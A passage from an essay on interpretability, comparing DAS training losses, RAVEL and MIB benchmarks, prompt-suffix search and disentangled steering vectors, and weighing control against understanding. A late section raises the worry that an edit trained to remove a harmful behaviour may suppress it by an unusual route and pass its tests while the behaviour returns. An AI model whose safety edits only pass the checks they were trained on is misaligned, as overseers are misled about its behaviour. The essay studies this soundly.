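The CDAS loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the source run gives "terrible" a probability of 0.6, "great" 0.1 and "boring" 0.3. One edit reproduces these probabilities exactly, and another gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. Cross-entropy is lower for the second edit (0.05 against 0.51) because it depends only on the probability of "terrible", while the CDAS loss is lower for the first (0 against about 0.10).

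Tanyel and Ayvaz trained CDAS alongside their other objectives. At the final state, the median effect of CDAS ranged from 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect $T$ across models, so the new loss removed nearly all of the excess there.

CDAS was much less successful inside the network. Like the squared-error loss aimed at $T$, it targets the full effect even at sites that normally produce only part of it. At 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no clear positive effect, cross-entropy DAS still changed the answer at 93% and CDAS at 80%. (The comparison is rough because CDAS had one training run per site and cross-entropy DAS had three.) Nearly all of CDAS's effects at these sites were smaller than $T$, so a target based on the full output did little to limit them.

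Training with a loss that has a target, such as squared error, appears to give up some control. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's results at the final state, directions trained with squared error made the model prefer the source's answer on 86% to 94% of pairs, compared with 96% to 100% for cross-entropy (these are medians for each model). Copying the whole state gave 93% to 97%, which is how often the model gets the source inputs right. Cross-entropy DAS therefore tends to make the model answer correctly even on some inputs that it normally gets wrong, which gives better control but a worse description of the model.

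A target doesn't have to weaken steering, though. One version of the edit by Heyman and Vandeputte, trained to match the states that an instruction produces, scored best on both parts of AxBench they used, ahead of prompting and several forms of LoRA. The target is good for control because the instruction already works well and the states come from a real prompt. The result also helps us understand the model, since it shows that edits whose strength varies from token to token can reproduce much of what an instruction does. It doesn't explain how the model gets from the instruction's words to those states.

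*LinEAS* defines its training target using only the model's states. It takes two sets of prompts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones, and trains edits that bring the distribution of the first set's states closer to that of the second in every layer. The prompts don't have to come in pairs. Earlier methods of this kind fitted each layer separately, without accounting for the effects on later layers, which could cause unintended changes on new inputs. Like the counterfactual latent loss and the penalty on unusual downstream activity, *LinEAS* gives training less freedom to use states the model doesn't normally compute.

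### Changing one thing and nothing else

A more demanding test is to change one property and check that related properties stay the same. RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for things with several attributes, such as cities. Suppose the base prompt is about Cairo and the source prompt is about Lima. An interchange that moves only the language should make the model say that people in Cairo speak Spanish but still say that Cairo is in Africa. RAVEL's Disentangle score is higher when the language changes and when the continent stays the same.

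Copying the whole state can't pass, because it turns Cairo into Lima in every respect. In MIB, a 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues that includes RAVEL's task, whole-state patching fails completely on these pairs. Patching only part of the state should do better here. Whole-state patching is still a useful reference for how far the answer about language moves, but not for the combined score.

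Isolation is useful for both control and understanding. Someone who wants to change the language a model associates with Cairo doesn't want the model to also place Cairo in South America, and someone who wants to understand the model needs to know whether it stores language separately from location. But a direction can pass the isolation test without being part of the model's normal computation. For example, it could combine a disconnected component that varies with a city's language and a dormant component that promotes the names of languages. An interchange along that direction would change the language and leave the continent alone. The test also covers only the attributes someone thought to include.

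Tanyel and Ayvaz's results suggest that this is a practical concern. At the final state, they found 224 combinations of model and RAVEL task in which some direction could exceed $T$, and cross-entropy DAS did so on RAVEL's test prompts in 223 of them. This can be missed in RAVEL's scores because, like IIA, they don't measure the size of an effect. Across all their tasks, DAS exceeded $T$ at the final state in 317 cases where both DAS and whole-state patching got every test pair right, so accuracy could not distinguish them.

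MIB compares methods for finding circuits and methods for locating variables on a shared set of tasks. It mostly scores the methods for locating variables by accuracy too, but on the task with two names it uses the squared distance between the model's logits and those the hypothesised algorithm predicts. This is better for understanding because it penalises methods that overshoot the predicted logits.

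A version of DAS trained on several attributes at once came first on RAVEL, and DAS was the best method for locating variables on MIB, where sparse-autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. DAS has since become the standard baseline, and a 2025 shared task that extends MIB reported methods scoring above it as significant gains. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that such a method may locate the variable better or may only have a larger excess, and suggest comparing each one with whole-state patching at the same site.

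Atticus Geiger, in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, explains why sparse autoencoders should do worse than DAS on these benchmarks. If researchers can specify what a feature should do, they already have the data to train a direction that does it. An autoencoder learns only from the states that inputs produce, not from the effects of changing those states, which Geiger sees as a serious weakness. DAS trains on the same kind of intervention that the benchmarks score, so its lead is partly due to this similarity between training and testing. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for finding features that nobody thought to look for.

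### Searching for an input instead

Another way to keep an intervention natural is to search for text that has the same effect. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) started with a difference-of-means vector, built from German and English versions of the same instructions and answers, that makes a model answer in German. Akar then searched for a short suffix to the prompt that makes the unedited model compute almost the same states as the steered one.

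Let $h^*_{\ell,i}$ be the steered state in layer $\ell$ at token $i$, and $h_{\ell,i}(s)$ the state that the unedited model computes when the prompt ends with suffix $s$. The search minimises

$$L(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \left\|h_{\ell,i}(s) - h^*_{\ell,i}\right\|^2$$

over four layers and a few fixed tokens between the prompt and the answer. Gradient descent can't adjust the suffix directly, because there is no token halfway between two words. Instead, the gradient suggests which replacements might lower the loss, and the search tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

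For German, the suffixes reproduced the vector's behaviour almost perfectly and transferred well to new prompts and other models. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered state almost never exactly matches one that a prompt can produce, but a prompt can apparently come close enough to have the same effect, at least for this behaviour. The German vector is therefore less likely to depend on a pathway that no input can activate.

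German is probably an easy case, since the words "answer in German" would also work. The suffixes can also be unreadable, and a strange string could trigger an unusual computation. To get readable suffixes, Akar added a step partway through the search in which another model rewrites the suffix as fluent text. The search then continues from the rewritten suffix.

We could use the same idea to build a vector. We would search for a prompt that produces the behaviour, then subtract the model's states without the prompt from its states with it. Every state in the calculation would come from a real input, so we would no longer be training the vector to point in whatever direction worked best. But adding the vector to the states of a different prompt may still give a state that no input produces. The search also still selects prompts for their effect, so it could find a shortcut in the input, just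 as DAS can find one in the states.

Searching over text limits an intervention to states that some sequence of tokens produces. Akar estimates how much this matters with "soft" suffixes, which replace the tokens with arbitrary vectors that gradient descent can adjust. It would be interesting to use the same search to try to reproduce states edited by DAS. If even a soft suffix couldn't come close to them, that would be some evidence that the edit relies on states outside the model's normal range, although the search might also have failed for other reasons.

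### Explaining a vector after it works

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, accept that a steering vector may mix several concepts and try to separate them afterwards. The vectors they split are differences of means, and so hand-specified. One of their examples contrasts answers to biomedical questions with answers to general instructions.

They match each token's state in the medical answers with the most similar state in the general answers and subtract the two. The matched tokens should have much in common, so the difference should mostly reflect the medical context. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 16 directions, uses about four for each difference, and can add them but not subtract them.

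GPT-5.4 names a direction by describing how the model's answers to ten ordinary instructions change when the direction is added to the model's states. Another model then checks whether the description fits the steered answers to 128 new instructions. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, four medical directions survived the final selection. Their labels were cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and complications.

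Each part had a more consistent effect than the whole vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues had a model name the main concept that each vector added to each of 128 answers, and measured how similar the names were. In the four medical experiments, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.21 for the original vectors and 0.33 to 0.46 for their parts. Selecting the best directions explains some of this improvement. But when they applied the same selection to randomly chosen differences, fewer directions passed in most settings, and those that did were less consistent.

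This is useful for control, because someone can now add the part about treatments without the part about gene regulation. It is much less clear what we can learn from the labels about the unsteered model. A label such as "medical treatment" describes what the model writes when someone adds the direction. The same procedure would give the label "negative reviews" to the difference between the output columns for "terrible" and "great" from the first section. That label would pass the check on new instructions, even though adding this difference bypasses the model's own classification of the review.

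A better test would start with ordinary text and no steering. If the model uses the first direction to represent cell signalling, its states should extend further along that direction in texts about cell signalling than in texts about surgery. Removing the direction should also make the model worse at predicting texts about cell signalling, with much less effect on texts about surgery. The parts found by Hiramatsu and colleagues have an advantage in this test, because they come from differences between real states and so must vary on natural inputs. But they may not vary with the concept in the label. The direction labelled "research findings", for example, also led to answers about training neural networks on several graphics processors.

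Jørgensen and Hansen use steering to test existing labels, which are based on when each feature is active. They argue that successful steering would confirm the labels. This is stronger evidence because the two tests can disagree. But because they tune the steering strength for each feature, a success doesn't show whether later layers respond as expected at the strengths that occur in ordinary text.

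A trained vector would be harder to explain in this way. A difference of means comes from thousands of individual differences, which the autoencoder can compare. Gradient descent returns a single list of numbers, with no obvious way to tell which of them belong together.

### Should success at control be the test?

These technical choices reflect a disagreement about what interpretability is for. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, wants to use them to control what a model learns from each training example. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes judging the tools by whether they make training produce the desired results. In one example, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate speech and learns both the maths and the style. When the "pirate" directions are removed from the training updates, the model still learns the style another way. This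 is a good argument for practical tests, because without one the directions might have looked like a complete account of pirate speech.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved towards practical tests. It looks for tasks that give feedback on the final goal, and doesn't think significant impact requires near-complete understanding. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues want researchers to show that their methods beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in varied settings and don't damage other abilities. They argue that real applications help show that a finding reflects the model rather than the method used to study it.

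To meet Orgad and colleagues' standard, an insight about the model must lead someone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done. A steering vector trained without any idea of how the model works would therefore not count, however well it steered. They also say that exploratory research with no immediate use is essential to the field.

Geiger doesn't regard control as the core of mechanistic interpretability. In the talk, Geiger distinguishes predicting, controlling and understanding a model, and uses "understanding" only for finding the algorithm that the model implements. If the aim is only to make a model sound angry, prompting and fine-tuning are strong alternatives to steering, and Geiger did not yet know of a setting where steering was clearly better. This part of the argument is weaker now that the best trained vectors beat prompting on some models, though a higher AxBench score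 doesn't bring us closer to finding the algorithm.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, warns against trying to achieve both understanding and practical results at once. It argues that a project can do slow interpretability work, get worse practical results than a simpler method, and then drop research that might have taught us something. Bao and colleagues avoid this by aiming only for practical results. They want steering vectors to be a viable engineering tool, so they judge them by their effect, the tuning they need and how well they preserve the model's abilities.

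This choice is reasonable, but control may eventually depend on understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares interpretability with other fields in which causal theories eventually produced better techniques, such as epidemiology, which benefits from genetics. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the possibility that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use, and leave the model's own route intact. The edit would pass the tests it was trained for, but the behaviour could return on inputs that the tests missed. Nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

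In a related objection to rankings by effect size, Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that a good score proves little when the method was trained on the same measure. Goodfire faces a similar problem because a tool used during training may no longer be an independent check on the result. It suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another.

This seems the right principle for steering too. For a trained vector, it means adding a test that the training did not reward, such as whether other attributes stay the same or whether disabling a particular head removes the effect.

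### Is the tradeoff forced?

Most of the conflict between control and understanding seems to come from the objectives currently used to optimize interventions. Changing the loss brought DAS close to $T$ at the final state and made it mostly avoid the visible planted pathways on GPT-2's pronoun task. Heyman and Vandeputte's best AxBench scores came from imitating a real prompt. These results don't prove that the edit works the way the model does, but they show that researchers can remove some misleading effects without losing much control.

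Part of the conflict between control and understanding would remain whatever loss was used to optimize the intervention. In the movie reviews, copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B has far too small an effect to change a clear verdict. Any edit to that site alone that changes the verdict must therefore have a larger effect than copying the model's own state there.

A researcher can avoid this by choosing a site that carries the whole effect, such as the final state, but an edit there can match $T$ exactly without showing where the model worked out the sentiment. The adjective in layer 8 is a better compromise. Even with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the DAS direction there has about the same effect as the whole state, which is roughly enough to change the verdict.
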